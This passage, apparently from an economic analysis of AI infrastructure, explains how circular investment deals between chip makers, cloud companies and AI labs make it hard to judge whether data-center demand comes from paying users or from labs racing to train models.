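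This test is hard to apply because some of the largest customers are AI labs. The BIS describes arrangements in which chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in a lab, and the lab commits to buying chips or computing power from them. The cloud company can then report a full data center and a long list of orders, even if the lab is renting the machines to get ahead of a rival. A developer with unsold capacity can also use it to train its own next model, so racing can keep machines busy when outside demand is weak. Capex and cloud revenue figures don't show how many computing hours go to training, how many serve the labs' paying users, or how much of the cost those users' payments cover, and a researcher would need all three to use the test.
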